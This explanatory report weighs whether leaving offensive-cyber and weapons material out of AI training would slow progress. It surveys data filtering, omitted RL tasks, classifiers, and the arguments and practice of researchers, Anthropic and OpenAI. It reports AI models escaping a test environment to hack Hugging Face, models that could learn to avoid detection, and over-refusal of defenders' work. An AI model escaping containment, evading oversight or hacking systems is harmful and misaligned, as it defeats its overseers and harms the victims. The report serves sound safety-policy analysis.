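# Would AI development slow if models were not trained on hacking and weapons?

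## Two kinds of training and what it means to leave one out

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, learn first from very large amounts of text and then from practice on set tasks. Companies build them to write software, answer questions and help with research. The same models can find security flaws in software and explain how dangerous pathogens behave. These abilities are dual-use, meaning they can serve both legitimate and harmful ends. As models have grown more capable, their developers have begun to restrict who may use them.

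Some people argue that developers of the most capable models (frontier models) should stop training them on offensive cybersecurity and weapons-related material. They expect developers to lose little by this, because models get their general ability from other training. Others reply that models gain dangerous skills along with general ones whatever the developer does, or that defenders need models that can attack. Much of this disagreement depends on how a model acquires a skill.

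### How a model comes by a skill

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey by more than 100 independent experts, describes model development as a series of stages. Developers first collect and clean data, when they can also remove examples that contain dangerous knowledge. In pretraining, the largest stage, the model learns to predict text from billions or trillions of examples. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Developers then fine-tune the pretrained model by training it further on a smaller set of data chosen for a particular purpose. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks and the training process rewards success. A computer can check the results in mathematics and programming, so people don't have to judge each attempt. Since early 2025, gains in ability have come increasingly from these later stages and from letting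 models compute for longer before they answer.

In pretraining, hacking material is text mixed in with everything else on the web. Some developers deliberately add more of it. *Cybersecurity AI (CAI) Dataset* (2026) lists many such efforts, including Foundation-Sec-8B. Its developers continued the pretraining of a small Meta model on 5.1 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) of security text. The resulting model matched a Meta model nearly nine times its size on security tasks.

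In fine-tuning, the material consists of worked examples. *CyberFactory* (2026) describes a method for turning public records of software vulnerabilities (flaws an attacker could use) into exercises in detecting flaws, writing patches and answering security questions.

Reinforcement learning needs a more elaborate setup called a task environment, which includes a sealed-off copy of some software, tools for working on it, and an automatic check. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026), a report by the Chinese company Xiaomi on a family of models, describes one such environment in unusual detail. The model receives the source code of a real program, a compiled version to run, and a description of a known bug, and it must construct an input that triggers that bug. Complex programs can crash in dozens of ways, so the model is rewarded only if the crash matches both the recorded type of flaw and its recorded place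 in the code. OSS-Fuzz, a public testing project, supplies tens of thousands of confirmed bugs for building such tasks.

Zhuo, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Training Language Model Agents to Find Vulnerabilities with CTF-Dojo*, assembled 658 capture-the-flag challenges for the same purpose. In these exercises, the player has to break into a program to recover a hidden string. Setting one up used to take an expert weeks, but their software does it in minutes.

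Triggering a bug is only an early step towards an exploit, which is working code that turns a vulnerability into control of a program or machine. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for its model Claude Opus 5 describes an internal test that scores models on how far they get towards an exploit. A model scores 0.2 for a crash that violates memory safety, 0.4 for being able to write to memory, 0.6 for controlling a pointer at an address of the attacker's choosing, 0.8 for writing a chosen value to a chosen place, and 1.0 for taking over what the program does next. A programmer who only wants to repair the flaw can often stop at the crash, and a model may be good at the early steps and poor at the later ones. Xiaomi's training task is also near the low end of this scale, although the company describes it as the foundation of exploit development.

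Weapons-related text is much harder to recognise because the knowledge that worries people is spread thinly through ordinary scientific papers. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) built a filter for knowledge bearing on biological weapons. Most of what it caught was biomedical, public health and virology papers, such as a review of whether infections play a part in Crohn's disease. It also caught a news item on oil prices and an encyclopedia page about a college basketball tournament, both of which mentioned COVID-19. The paper prints a dozen sample documents, none of which is about weapons.

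### Capability focus and hazard focus

This report distinguishes two ways a developer can direct training. *Capability focus* means training a model in general skills such as coding and reasoning, without aiming any training at dangerous skills. *Hazard focus* means deliberately training it in dangerous skills such as writing exploits, whatever the developer's motive. A company that teaches a model to attack in order to test a hospital's defences has a hazard focus, and so does one that plans to sell the skill to an army.

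A single training run can include both general training and training on hacking. In Xiaomi's reinforcement learning, coding made up 68% of the tasks, visual design 13%, general tool use 12%, cybersecurity 4%, and exercises in following context the remaining 3%. Each training step used 1,568 tasks, and the model attempted each one 16 times. About 63 of those tasks involved hacking. A developer who wanted to train only general capabilities would replace those 63 with other tasks.

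Large American developers have differed on whether to train models on cyber tasks. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.3‑Codex* (2026) describes the model as the first the company had directly trained to identify vulnerabilities. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5* (July 2026) states that the company intentionally left cyber tasks out of Opus 5's training, as it had with the previous model.

Claude Sonnet 4.5, an earlier Anthropic model, is harder to classify. Anthropic had a small team improve the model's skill at finding and patching vulnerabilities, while avoiding work that clearly favoured attackers, such as advanced exploitation. This probably counts as hazard focus, since an attacker also has to find a flaw before exploiting it. But it is milder than training on exploits, and an argument against one does not automatically apply to the other. The wording of a request also doesn't establish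 whether the answer will help an attacker or a defender. OpenAI's *Trusted access for cyber* gives the example of a user who asks a model to find vulnerabilities in "my code" and may be about to either fix the program or break into it.

Focusing training on general capability does not guarantee a harmless model. A by-product skill is an ability that appears because a model became more capable in general, without training aimed at that ability. Claude Opus 5 has considerable by-product skill in hacking.

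### Omitting tasks and filtering data

A developer can leave out deliberate training in hacking by not building the environments for it. Such environments, for example a set of 658 working break-in challenges, are only in a training run if someone deliberately puts them there. Leaving them out takes no effort and doesn't affect any other data. The model still has whatever it learned about security from pretraining text and from learning to program.

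Developers can't leave out weapons knowledge in the same way, because models pick it up during pretraining. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (Rathi and Radford, 2026) says that pretraining gives models their capabilities "essentially indiscriminately". The virology that helps a model assist vaccine research is largely the same virology that worries biosecurity experts. To leave it out, developers have to filter the data, which means finding the relevant material and removing it before the model learns from it. Any filter has to separate dangerous biology from the rest, and it will sometimes misclassify material. Developers also want models to learn much of what is closely related to the dangerous material. For example, Anthropic advertises Opus 5's gains in organic chemistry and in predicting how changes to a protein affect its function.

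The difference is probably partly because a computer can check an attack on software easily and reliably, which reinforcement learning at scale requires. The only comparable check for a pathogen is laboratory work.

The accounts that Anthropic, OpenAI and Xiaomi give of their 2026 models report no training in weapons design. Xiaomi's list of task types contains nothing on weapons. Anthropic treats chemical and biological ability as a danger to measure and guard against, and tests whether a model could significantly help someone with a basic technical education make a known weapon. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) likewise places the model in its "High" risk category for biology and chemistry, with corresponding safeguards. The companies do not deny training models on weapons, however, and Anthropic describes the training data of Opus 5 in only a few sentences, so the lack of any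 mention is limited evidence. If they do no such training, they have no weapons tasks to cancel, and a demand that they stop training models on weapons amounts to a demand that they filter their training data.

Some developers of specialised biological models already filter their training data. According to *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026), the developers of Evo 2, a genome model, left out viruses that infect animals, plants and other eukaryotes, and the developers of ESM3-open, a protein model, left out a large set of viral proteins. Deciding what to leave out is easier with this data than with English prose, because sequence databases record which organism each entry comes from.

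Filtering data and omitting tasks both act before the model has the skill. A developer can also act afterwards, in three main ways:

- *Unlearning* is further training meant to remove knowledge from a finished model. Rathi and Radford note that current methods give way after a few steps of fine-tuning by someone who wants the knowledge back.
- *Refusal training* teaches the model to decline dangerous requests. The ability remains underneath, and users can sometimes reach it with a cleverly worded prompt.
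- A *safety classifier* is a separate system that watches a model's traffic and blocks dangerous requests. For Opus 5, Anthropic screens all traffic with a probe that reads the model's internal activity and passes anything suspicious to a second model for a decision. The classifiers let users look for vulnerabilities in source code but block the writing of exploits.

Developers sometimes go beyond leaving out training and try to weaken a particular ability, without filtering any data. In *‘We experimented with efforts to differentially reduce these capabilities’*, Bathgate reported for the trade site ITPro that Anthropic had tried to weaken Claude Opus 4.7's cyber abilities in particular.

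Developers can add refusals and classifiers to any model, and they apply unlearning to a model that has already had the disputed training. None of these three measures can show whether AI would advance more slowly without that training. The argument about slowing concerns filtering and omission, and the other measures are relevant only as alternatives.

### What "slowed" could mean

People who say that a restriction would slow AI down do not all have the same loss in mind.

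One possible loss is that a model trained with the same computing power becomes less capable in general. Rathi and Radford measure this with what they call compute slowdown. They train a model on filtered data with computing power *C* and record how well it predicts text in some field. They then work out the smaller amount, *C*₀, with which a model trained on unfiltered data would have predicted that text equally well. The slowdown is *C*/*C*₀. A slowdown of 10 in medicine means that the model trained on filtered data predicts medical text only as well as one trained on unfiltered data with a tenth of the computing power. A large slowdown is the goal in the field that the filter targets, but a slowdown well above 1 in coding or mathematics would be a real loss, and it is the one that critics of filtering have most reason to fear.

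Leaving out hacking could also slow AI research. Models now help build other models. OpenAI's staff, for example, used early versions of GPT-5.3-Codex to debug its own training, manage its deployment and diagnose test results. If leaving out hacking made such a model worse at engineering, its successor would arrive later, and so might the one after that. The delay would not necessarily be proportional to the loss in general ability. A small loss in a skill that researchers use every day could slow research more than a larger loss in clinical medicine.

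The remaining sense is money and time. O'Brien and colleagues' filter used less than 1% of the computing power that training took, and ran in about a day and a half on 80 chips. Omitting tasks saves money, at least at the training stage. Xiaomi spent $2.6 million on reinforcement learning for the larger of its two models, and if the cyber tasks cost as much per attempt as the rest, their share was roughly $100,000, not counting the work of building them. Lost sales could easily be larger, since security firms may pay for a model that can attack and go elsewhere if they can't get one. The company would bear that loss, but its models could keep improving at everything else as fast as before.

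## The case for leaving dangerous skills out of training

Ordinary users who want a model to build a payroll system or explain a chemistry lesson don't need one that can take over a stranger's computer. If the material that teaches dangerous skills is a small, separate part of the training data, a developer can drop it and keep nearly everything people pay for. Criminals would get less help from the model, and it could do less damage if it ever acted against its users.

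Shay Ben Moshe, a mathematician with a background in cybersecurity research, made an early and full version of this case in *On excluding dangerous information from training* (2023), a short post on the forum LessWrong, where he writes as ShayBenMoshe. His replies to commenters date from about the end of 2023, since they come after he remarked on OpenAI's dismissal of Sam Altman that November.

He cautioned that the proposal did not directly address the alignment problem (how to make AI systems pursue the aims people intend), would leave some risks from the next few generations of models in place, and would do little about superintelligence.

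### What Ben Moshe would remove, and why

The material he would remove includes every entry in the CVE list, the public catalogue of known vulnerabilities, along with exploits for them. It also includes general classes of flaw, such as the heap overflow, in which a program writes past the end of a block of memory. He would remove attack techniques such as return-oriented programming, which builds an attack from fragments of the victim program's own code, and tools such as Metasploit, a collection of ready-made exploits.

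The list also includes defences, such as address space layout randomisation, in which the operating system loads a program at unpredictable places in memory. An attacker has to know about such a defence to get around it. A model that hadn't been trained on this material would have to invent attacks without knowing which defences they had to overcome.

Ben Moshe is less sure about technical accounts of real break-ins and the source code of software that attackers often probe, such as the part of Linux that handles network traffic. Ordinary programmers work on that code too, so removing it would probably do more harm to a model's general programming ability.

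He thinks the filtering would be easy. A developer could fine-tune a small language model to recognise the material, much of which has a distinctive vocabulary. He also expects developers to have little reason to refuse. Most legitimate uses don't require attack skills, and he thinks the information is self-contained enough that a model trained without it would be about as good at everything else. Developers would also gain some protection against lawsuits and bad publicity.

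Leaving dangerous skills out of training is meant to make misuse by human attackers harder. A criminal who wanted the missing skills would have to train an advanced model, or obtain an existing model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and fine-tune them. In 2023 Ben Moshe wrote that either route took significant know-how, money and time. Open-weight models have since made the second route easier.

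Ben Moshe also argues that leaving hacking out of training would, for a time, hold back models that pursue aims their developers never intended. Many accounts of how such a model could do serious harm involve hacking. A model that had never read about hacking would have to look up the techniques as it worked or reinvent them. He expected models to become dangerous in other ways before they could do either, so their ignorance of hacking would limit them until then. Researchers could use that time to work on safety, with help from models that were powerful but not extremely so.

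Security testers, scientists and armies would still want models that can attack. Ben Moshe argues that they can train narrow ones. He considers a narrow model less worrying even if it hacks well, presumably because it lacks the broad competence to do much on its own initiative.

The specialist market that Ben Moshe foresaw does exist, but at least one model in it may have the broad competence he hoped specialists could do without. Futurum Group's *Why AI Learned to Attack Before It Learned to Defend* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Cyber completed about 95% of a set of advanced attack tasks, against 1.5% to 2% for standard models, though some of that gap may come from standard models refusing the work. The model's name suggests that it is a version of OpenAI's general GPT-5.6 with attack skill added.

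He also thought it was a good time to establish a norm, because public interest in AI risk had just surged. The most safety-minded developers could start voluntarily, and others might follow once somebody had built a standard filtering tool. He proposed the measure as a first test of regulating training data because it was cheap and concrete, and he expected it to make later regulation easier.

The industry as a whole has not adopted such a norm. OpenAI trained GPT-5.3-Codex directly to find vulnerabilities, and Xiaomi devotes a small share of its reinforcement learning to hacking. Ben Moshe seems to have underestimated the commercial incentive to train these skills. The *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025), in a November update, notes that limiting a model's abilities can conflict with a company's commercial aims, and gives coding as an example of a skill valuable to customers and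 useful to attackers.

Regulation would also be harder than he allowed for, because an inspector would need to see the training data. Anthropic describes the training data for Opus 5 as a proprietary mix that includes text written by other models. If one of those models could hack, the new model could learn some of that skill from its text, so an inspector would have to check more than the text the developer collected from the web.

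### The assumption that models learn slowly

Part of the argument relied on the low sample efficiency of language models in 2023, meaning that they needed many examples of something in training to learn it. Ben Moshe inferred that the filter didn't have to be perfect, because a few stray articles on an attack technique wouldn't teach a model to use it.

Leaving dangerous skills out of pretraining still seems reasonable. The *International AI Safety Report 2025* warns that developers can't easily ensure they have removed every harmful document from such large datasets. But it calls the approach promising, more so for complex harmful behaviour, such as helping to develop a weapon, than for simple behaviour, such as producing offensive text. That would make sense if a complex skill depends on many pieces of knowledge, so that a model with only a few of them can't learn the skill. Writing a working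 exploit is closer to a complex skill than a simple one.

The assumption fails for what a model learns while it is working. Models can now read a page they have never seen and act on it immediately. Ben Moshe recognized this as one way around his proposal, but did not expect it soon. In RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, researchers gave hacking challenges to models that were publicly available in 2026. The models solved every challenge in under an hour, for less than $20 in total, and the researchers' prompts contained no meaningful security knowledge. Fairly skilled people using 2025 chatbots had failed some of the same challenges.

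So the capable agents that Ben Moshe placed in the future already exist. But RAND's models were presumably pretrained on a lot of security material, so we don't know from this result how far a model would get if its developer had left that material out and it had to learn from the web as it worked.

Leaving known vulnerabilities out of training now protects less than leaving out other dangerous knowledge. A flaw is most useful to attackers soon after its publication, before everyone has installed the fix. Opus 5 came out in late July 2026 with a knowledge cutoff of May, so a flaw published in June was missing from its training whatever Anthropic filtered. An attacker could paste the announcement into the prompt. Removing the whole CVE list might still be worthwhile, because it would take away a huge stock of worked examples from which a model can learn how flaws arise in general. Ben Moshe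 gave a different reason, which was that knowledge of particular recent flaws helps people attack unpatched machines.

His proposal also covers only text. A model that had read nothing about exploits could still learn to write them through reinforcement learning, if its developer built tasks that teach it to. An updated version would have to leave out those tasks as well as the documents.

Leaving out the tasks could matter more than the filtering, if one explanation of Anthropic's strongest hacking model is correct. Anthropic restricted access to Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 because of its hacking abilities. *Thoughts On Claude Mythos* (2026), a blog post from that month, attributes the jump in ability to new training in attack and defence. Anthropic already had the sandboxes and other machinery for training models to write software, so adding security tasks would have been a natural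 next step. The test results partly fit this explanation, with huge gains in cybersecurity, substantial gains in software engineering and smaller ones in most other areas. If the post is right, Anthropic chose to teach skill at that level and could have left it out. However, the post's explanation is an outsider's inference, and Anthropic says the skills emerged from general improvements in coding, reasoning and autonomy.

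### Would the model write insecure code?

The first critic to reply to Ben Moshe argued that a model that knows nothing about security will write insecure programs. People put a lot of code on the internet without having anyone security-conscious read it first. Some flaws let a stranger run commands on the machine, and criminals collect such machines into networks called botnets. At best, the model would know its limits and warn users to get secure code elsewhere, but the critic expected people in a hurry to ignore the warning.

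The same critic suggested that leaving all code out of training would at least avoid this problem, because the model's inability to program would be obvious. When a model programs well but knows nothing about security, the approach appears to have worked, and the harm comes later, partly to other people. The critic suspected a similar problem in biology, where the missing knowledge would be lab safety guidelines rather than secure coding.

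Ben Moshe agreed that knowing nothing about security could make a model's code less safe, but he argued that writing safe code and attacking systems take quite different knowledge. Programmers need to know the common mistakes and how to avoid them, so Ben Moshe would keep that material, at least for models that write code. Programmers don't need return-oriented programming, and they rarely have to think about address space layout randomisation because the compiler and operating system handle it. He also wondered whether examples of unsafe code in the training data might lead models to write more of it.

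Ben Moshe's distinction is sound, but it is narrower than his original list. That list included classes of vulnerability such as heap overflows, when the text discusses them as vulnerabilities. But a good explanation of why a C programmer must check the length of an input usually describes what an attacker can do if they don't. The list also included fuzzers, which feed malformed input to software until something breaks. Attackers use them, and so do developers testing their own work. A filter that followed Ben Moshe's reply would have to keep much of this material. It would also have to separate explanations of a flaw from instructions for exploiting it, often within the same document, which is harder than recognising technical vocabulary.

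If models need many examples before they learn anything, as Ben Moshe assumes, they may also need many real vulnerabilities before they learn to avoid them, so leaving those out of training could make their code less secure. He anticipated this objection and thought the effect would be insignificant, but he gave no evidence. He suggested measuring it with CyberSecEval, a benchmark from Meta that includes a test of whether models write safe code. A good experiment would train two models that differ only in whether their training data included attack material, then compare the security of the programs they write.

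Some evidence from research on toxic text supports the critic. *Teaching Models to Understand (but not Generate) High-risk Data* (2025) cites several studies in which models that had seen toxic text in pretraining were better at recognising and handling harmful requests. Models trained only on clean text didn't acquire that ability. A model might likewise need to have seen attacks to notice when code is vulnerable to them.

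The paper proposes a method, SLUNG, meant to keep the benefit by leaving the risky text in the training data but marking the risky tokens. Normally, training rewards a model for predicting each next token. SLUNG instead either ignores the model's predictions on the marked tokens or penalises the model for giving them a high probability. The model still reads those tokens as context for the harmless text around them, so it learns something about them without learning to produce them. In one experiment, models trained this way on documents about invented entities could answer questions about the entities accurately while avoiding their names.

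It would be useful if this worked for exploits, because a model could learn to recognise an attack without learning to write one. But a skill is much harder to withhold than a name, because a model that can program and understands exactly how an exploit works may be able to write it.

Anthropic's practice supports the view that secure coding overlaps with the early steps of an attack. *Claude Opus 5* (2026), Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter review of that model's documentation, quotes the company's reasons for letting every user search source code for vulnerabilities. Anthropic regards finding bugs as a central part of writing secure software, and expects the change to help both professionals and hobbyists. It still blocks the same search in compiled programs, where the person searching often lacks the source code and is more likely to be an attacker. On this view, a good coding model should be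 able to find flaws, and only the later steps of an attack are clear candidates to leave out of training.

### Would it distract from a bigger danger?

Another commenter found Ben Moshe's post convincing but worried that it would draw attention away from the risk of a model clever enough to learn hacking from scratch. The commenter didn't think this was a reason to keep quiet about a true point. Ben Moshe shared the worry and said it was why he had opened with a list of what the proposal wouldn't do. He urged others writing about the subject to do the same.

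The worry is more pressing now than it was in 2023. A company can truthfully say it didn't train a model to hack, and a listener may conclude that the model can't. That conclusion can be wrong, since Opus 5 became much better at cyber tasks without such training. The remedy is to test models for hacking skill whatever their training contained, as Anthropic did with Opus 5. Testing and omission mostly don't compete for the same effort, so the worry is mainly a reason not to overstate what omission achieves.

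### Later arguments for omission

A related proposal appeared slightly before Ben Moshe's, in May 2023, on the same blog as the later post about Mythos. *The case for removing AI alignment and ML from the training dataset* (2023) recommends removing documents that could help a model resist control by explaining how models work inside or how researchers detect and stop misbehaving models. The crudest version would delete LessWrong, other AI alignment forums, and the machine-learning papers on a large preprint server.

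The blog post makes the most general version of the economic argument. A model that knew nothing would be very safe but useless, so safety and usefulness must conflict at some point. But the post argues that developers could now gain a lot of safety by giving up very little ability. Ben Moshe's claim that hacking knowledge is self-contained is a specific case of this argument. Experiments can test whether the trade-off is really that small, and by 2025 researchers such as O'Brien and colleagues were running controlled tests of filtering for biology.

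In July 2026, OpenAI revealed that two of its models had escaped from a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models (Fortune, 2026). *We need a global training cutoff of April 2026* proposes that developers exclude from training anything the attack has influenced. Otherwise, future models would read how people detected and responded to the attack, and could use this to avoid detection. They would also have a detailed example of many AI agents cooperating in a break-in.

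A cutoff date is much simpler to apply than a filter for hacking, but models would fall further behind on science, software and news every month. Opus 5's cutoff, May 2026, was already later than the proposed date. Developers could let models look up recent events on the web, but the web also contains accounts of the attack.

Two other responses to the incident did not propose changing what models learn. Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of the AI industry, called in *OpenAI’s disconcerting hack of HuggingFace* for companies to slow down or pause until they had improved security and safety. That would hold back general ability along with hacking, a problem that leaving hacking out of training is meant to avoid. *The OpenAI Hack Shows the Genie Is Out of the Bottle*, on the security expert Bruce Schneier's website, is sceptical of all restrictions, arguing that smaller open models can do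 the same things with better supporting software.

Some observers expect developers, for commercial reasons, to move towards models with limited purposes. When Anthropic tried to weaken the cyber skills of Opus 4.7, Bathgate wrote at ITPro that he couldn't remember another developer holding back a frontier model in this way. He thought the Opus family might split into models that specialise in different tasks if the attempt worked.

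### Anthropic's policy

Among large developers, Anthropic has come closest to adopting the proposal, with its recent general-purpose models. The company says it "intentionally avoided" training Opus 5 on cyber tasks, as it had with Opus 4.8. It published the Opus 4.8 system card on 28 May 2026, less than two months after it restricted Mythos Preview.

Anthropic words the policy differently in different places. The system card for Opus 5 describes the model as "not specifically trained for cyber tasks". The card for Sonnet 5, a less capable model, uses the looser phrase "not a model optimized for cyber capabilities". Both cards say the model's cyber skill likely comes from general ability rather than targeted training. Anthropic's firmest wording is that it "intentionally avoided" training the two Opus models on cyber tasks. It hasn't said that it removed writing about hacking from the pretraining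 data, which is what Ben Moshe asked for.

Anthropic also has a model, Mythos 5, that is not on general release and remains well ahead of Opus 5 at turning vulnerabilities into exploits. Anthropic's position therefore concerns widely available models and doesn't commit the company to leaving attack skills out of everything it builds.

Omission also lets safety classifiers interrupt legitimate work less often, because a model that is worse at attacking needs less monitoring. Ben Moshe didn't mention this benefit. Anthropic expects the cyber classifiers on Opus 5 to intervene about 85% less often than those on Fable 5, its most capable model for general use. Mowshowitz reports that on one coding benchmark, the rate at which safety classifiers triggered fell from 42% to 5%. Omission doesn't account for all of these reductions, because Anthropic also decided to allow searches of source code,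 and Mowshowitz suspects that the company improved the classifiers themselves.

He writes that leaving out cyber training and keeping the model at its present size "won't work for long", although it gains some time and meanwhile gives defenders a relatively better tool. He suspects that size accounts for part of the remaining gap between Opus 5 and Mythos 5. If so, a larger general-purpose model could close some of it without cyber training.

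## The case for teaching models to attack

Some opponents of leaving hacking out of training think it achieves little, because the ability to attack comes from general reasoning about code. Others think it does harm, because defenders need models that can attack in order to find flaws before criminals do.

People often argue both that general training gives models the skill to attack anyway and that defenders need models with that skill. These arguments weaken each other. If general training supplies the skill, defenders will get it without deliberate training. The argument about defenders works only if deliberate training adds something, but a developer could also keep whatever it adds from criminals by leaving that training out.

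Zhuo, Ding and colleagues (2026) make both arguments at length in *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack*. The paper's first author also led the work on CTF-Dojo's break-in challenges.

### Does attack skill come from attack data?

Developers who filter for cyber risk remove things like malware, vulnerable code and leaked passwords. Zhuo and colleagues think the main danger comes instead from a model's general ability to reason and write code. A model that understands how a program works can infer where it will fail and build an attack from first principles. Much obscure software never appeared in any training data, so a model that attacks it can't be relying on memory. Models with tools can also look up what the filter removed. A filter also has to catch nearly everything, because an attacker needs only an occasional success.

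Developers have noticed the same link between general ability and hacking. OpenAI observed in *Introducing GPT‑5.2‑Codex* (December 2025) that its models' general improvements had carried over into cybersecurity. Anthropic explains Claude Mythos Preview's abilities similarly.

Zhuo and colleagues didn't test their claim by training a model on filtered data and measuring what it could still do. They also discuss only removing data, not leaving out reinforcement learning tasks, though elsewhere in the paper they expect such tasks to make a large difference. They say that models pretrained on security text can analyse problems, and that agents following a workflow designed by experts can solve capture-the-flag challenges and find minor flaws. To find serious, previously unknown flaws, they recommend training agents in realistic environments. If they are right, a developer who doesn't build those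 environments limits its models' ability to find such flaws.

OpenAI's *Daybreak* (June 2026) gives a rough idea of how much difference security training makes. It compares GPT-5.5, a general model, with GPT-5.5-Cyber, a version trained further for security work.

| Test | What the model has to do | GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.5-Cyber |
|---|---|---|---|
| CyberGym | Reproduce a known vulnerability | 81.8% | 85.6% |
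| SEC-bench Pro | Find flaws in complex software and demonstrate them | 63.1% | 69.8% |
| ExploitGym | Turn a known vulnerability into a working exploit | 25.95% | 39.5% |

The extra training made little difference to reproducing flaws, but it raised the exploit score by half. Some of that gain may come from the Cyber version refusing fewer requests. GPT-5.5 is also a poor stand-in for a model that was never taught to hack, because OpenAI had begun training models to find vulnerabilities a few releases earlier and presumably continued. Still, the results suggest that leaving out such training can limit a model's ability to exploit flaws but does little to limit its ability to find them.

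### Attacks that rarely succeed

The argument about defenders begins with the cost of an attack. Zhuo and colleagues imagine a skilled criminal who has no state backing and is limited mainly by labour. This criminal tries to make the largest total profit from many victims, so it matters little who they are.

An attack is profitable on average when the chance of success multiplied by the value of a success is greater than the cost of the attempt. Suppose, for illustration, that a successful break-in is worth $1,000. A human expert whose attempts cost $500 each has to succeed half the time to break even, while an AI agent whose attempts cost $1 each has to succeed only once in a thousand. An agent that makes things up or gives up halfway could therefore still make money for an attacker, even though it would be a poor employee.

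Taking a program apart and writing a reliable attack on it takes about the same work whether the program has a hundred users or a hundred million. Criminals have therefore concentrated on widely used software, which has given small programs some protection. Cheap agents weaken that protection. Zhuo and colleagues worry particularly about niche web services and the neglected software inside devices, which can give an attacker a way into more important systems.

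Agents could also make each break-in more lucrative. Criminals have often used ransomware, which locks a victim's files until the victim pays, because finding what was worth stealing from each victim took too long. An agent can read the documents, images and recordings on a machine and adapt its plan to what it finds.

Zhuo and colleagues conclude that defenders need agents to attack their systems before criminals do, much as companies have long hired people to test their security by breaking in. When an agent finds flaws, trying to exploit them shows which ones a criminal could use, so defenders know which to fix first if they don't have time to fix them all.

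The low cost of automated defence is a strong argument for using it widely, but defensive agents don't have to be able to attack. An agent that can find and repair a flaw for a few dollars helps the owner of a small program even if the agent can't write an exploit. The case for teaching agents to attack depends on how much it helps to know which flaws are exploitable.

### Training attackers in a closed range

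Zhuo and colleagues want better tests, because existing ones leave out important steps in an attack, such as chaining several exploits together or controlling a machine after breaking in. They also want developers to train agents through reinforcement learning in cyber ranges, which are replicas of real computer systems built for practice.

The last proposal is to control the resulting agents. Developers would test each version and use the results to decide where it could run. The agents best at attacking would stay inside isolated, audited ranges that record everything they do. Developers would then use those records to train separate agents that only detect and repair flaws, and would release those.

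Some of the paper's evidence is already out of date. It cites a best score of 28.9% on CyberGym as evidence that agents struggle to analyse large projects, but GPT-5.5 scored 81.8% four months later. The paper also says existing agents can find only non-critical flaws outside competitions, which was no longer true by May.

The containment plan also looks less reliable now. The OpenAI models that hacked Hugging Face in July had first escaped from a test environment, and The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported in August that OpenAI admitted it could have reacted sooner. A model trained to break into computer systems is especially difficult to keep inside one. Isolated ranges may still be worth building, but developers can't assume that they will contain the models.

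Zhuo and colleagues respond to several objections:

- **Training may be too hard.** Good records of real attacks are scarce, labelling them takes experts, and agents are clumsy with specialist tools. The authors accept this and call for machine-learning and security researchers to work together. They also concede that keeping expert-level skill in responsible hands would be harder still.
- **Criminals may not adopt unreliable agents.** The authors reply that early phishing kits were unreliable too, and still made money. They also cite a 2025 report by Anthropic on a spying campaign that AI had orchestrated.
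- **AI progress may stall.** The authors think it would be reckless to plan on this, and the CyberGym scores since February support them.

They consider the risk that training better attackers for defence might also give criminals better attackers, but only as a problem to solve through containment. People who favour omitting this training would press that objection hardest.

### OpenAI's practice

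OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model it had trained directly to find vulnerabilities, on 5 February 2026. The model solved 77.6% of OpenAI's capture-the-flag hacking challenges, compared with 67.4% for GPT-5.2-Codex. The direct training may explain the gain, but so may better command-line skills, which hackers use constantly. The model also improved by 13 percentage points on a test of ordinary command-line work.

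According to OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026), the company expected many models with cyber skills, some of them open-weight, to become widely available soon, so it wanted its own models to strengthen defence from the outset. It rated GPT-5.3-Codex "High" for cybersecurity on its internal scale of dangerous capabilities as a precaution, without definitive evidence that the model reached that level. Goldman (2026), in *OpenAI's new model leaps ahead in coding capabilities*, reported that the company also held back full API access, which would have let customers automate the model at scale.

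Under the trusted-access scheme, people who verify their identity get fewer refusals when they do security work. They still may not use the models to steal data, create malware or test systems without permission. By April, OpenAI was expanding the scheme to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams. It argued in *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) that no company should decide centrally who gets to defend themselves, and that clear criteria such as identity checks should determine access. An identity check is weaker evidence of what someone intends to do than of who they are.

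OpenAI then released a series of models specifically for security work:

- **GPT-5.4-Cyber (April)** had extra training in cyber skills, and could analyse compiled programs without their source code.
- **GPT-5.5-Cyber (May, with a full version in June)** began as a preview that OpenAI had trained mainly to refuse less. The full version was also more capable.
- **GPT-5.6-Cyber (August)** came with a warning, in *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026), that defenders had limited time to prepare for fully autonomous attacks.
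- **GPT-6 Cyber (November)** is, in the words of OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Cyber*, a model "trained to find and validate exploitable vulnerabilities" within limits that researchers set.

In nine months, OpenAI went from teaching a model to find flaws to releasing one that is very good at exploiting them. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Releases GPT-6 Cyber to Approved Defenders and Rates It Critical* (2026) reports OpenAI's finding that GPT-6 Cyber reproduced 1,724 vulnerabilities in Linux and wrote working exploits for 948 of them, compared with 166 for the general model GPT-5.6 Sol using the same supporting software. OpenAI rates GPT-6 Cyber "Critical" for cybersecurity, one step above "High".

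It also scored 48.5% on ExploitGym, compared with 32.1% for GPT-5.6-Cyber. The older GPT-5.5-Cyber had scored 39.5% in June, so OpenAI probably changed the test or how it runs the test. Scores from different announcements may therefore not be comparable.

The May preview shows that defenders don't always need a model with new skills. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) describes their complaints about how often models refused legitimate work. A developer can fix those refusals by letting verified users past the safeguards, without teaching the model anything more about attack.

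### What defenders have fixed

Through Project Glasswing, Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to selected organisations in April so they could secure important software. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that the company and about 50 partners had found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws by 22 May.

As of the same date, Anthropic had reported 1,596 flaws to 281 open-source projects and knew of 97 patches, or about 6%, according to company figures quoted in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026). In *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, Schneier found it strange that so few flaws had been patched and criticised Anthropic for withholding details.

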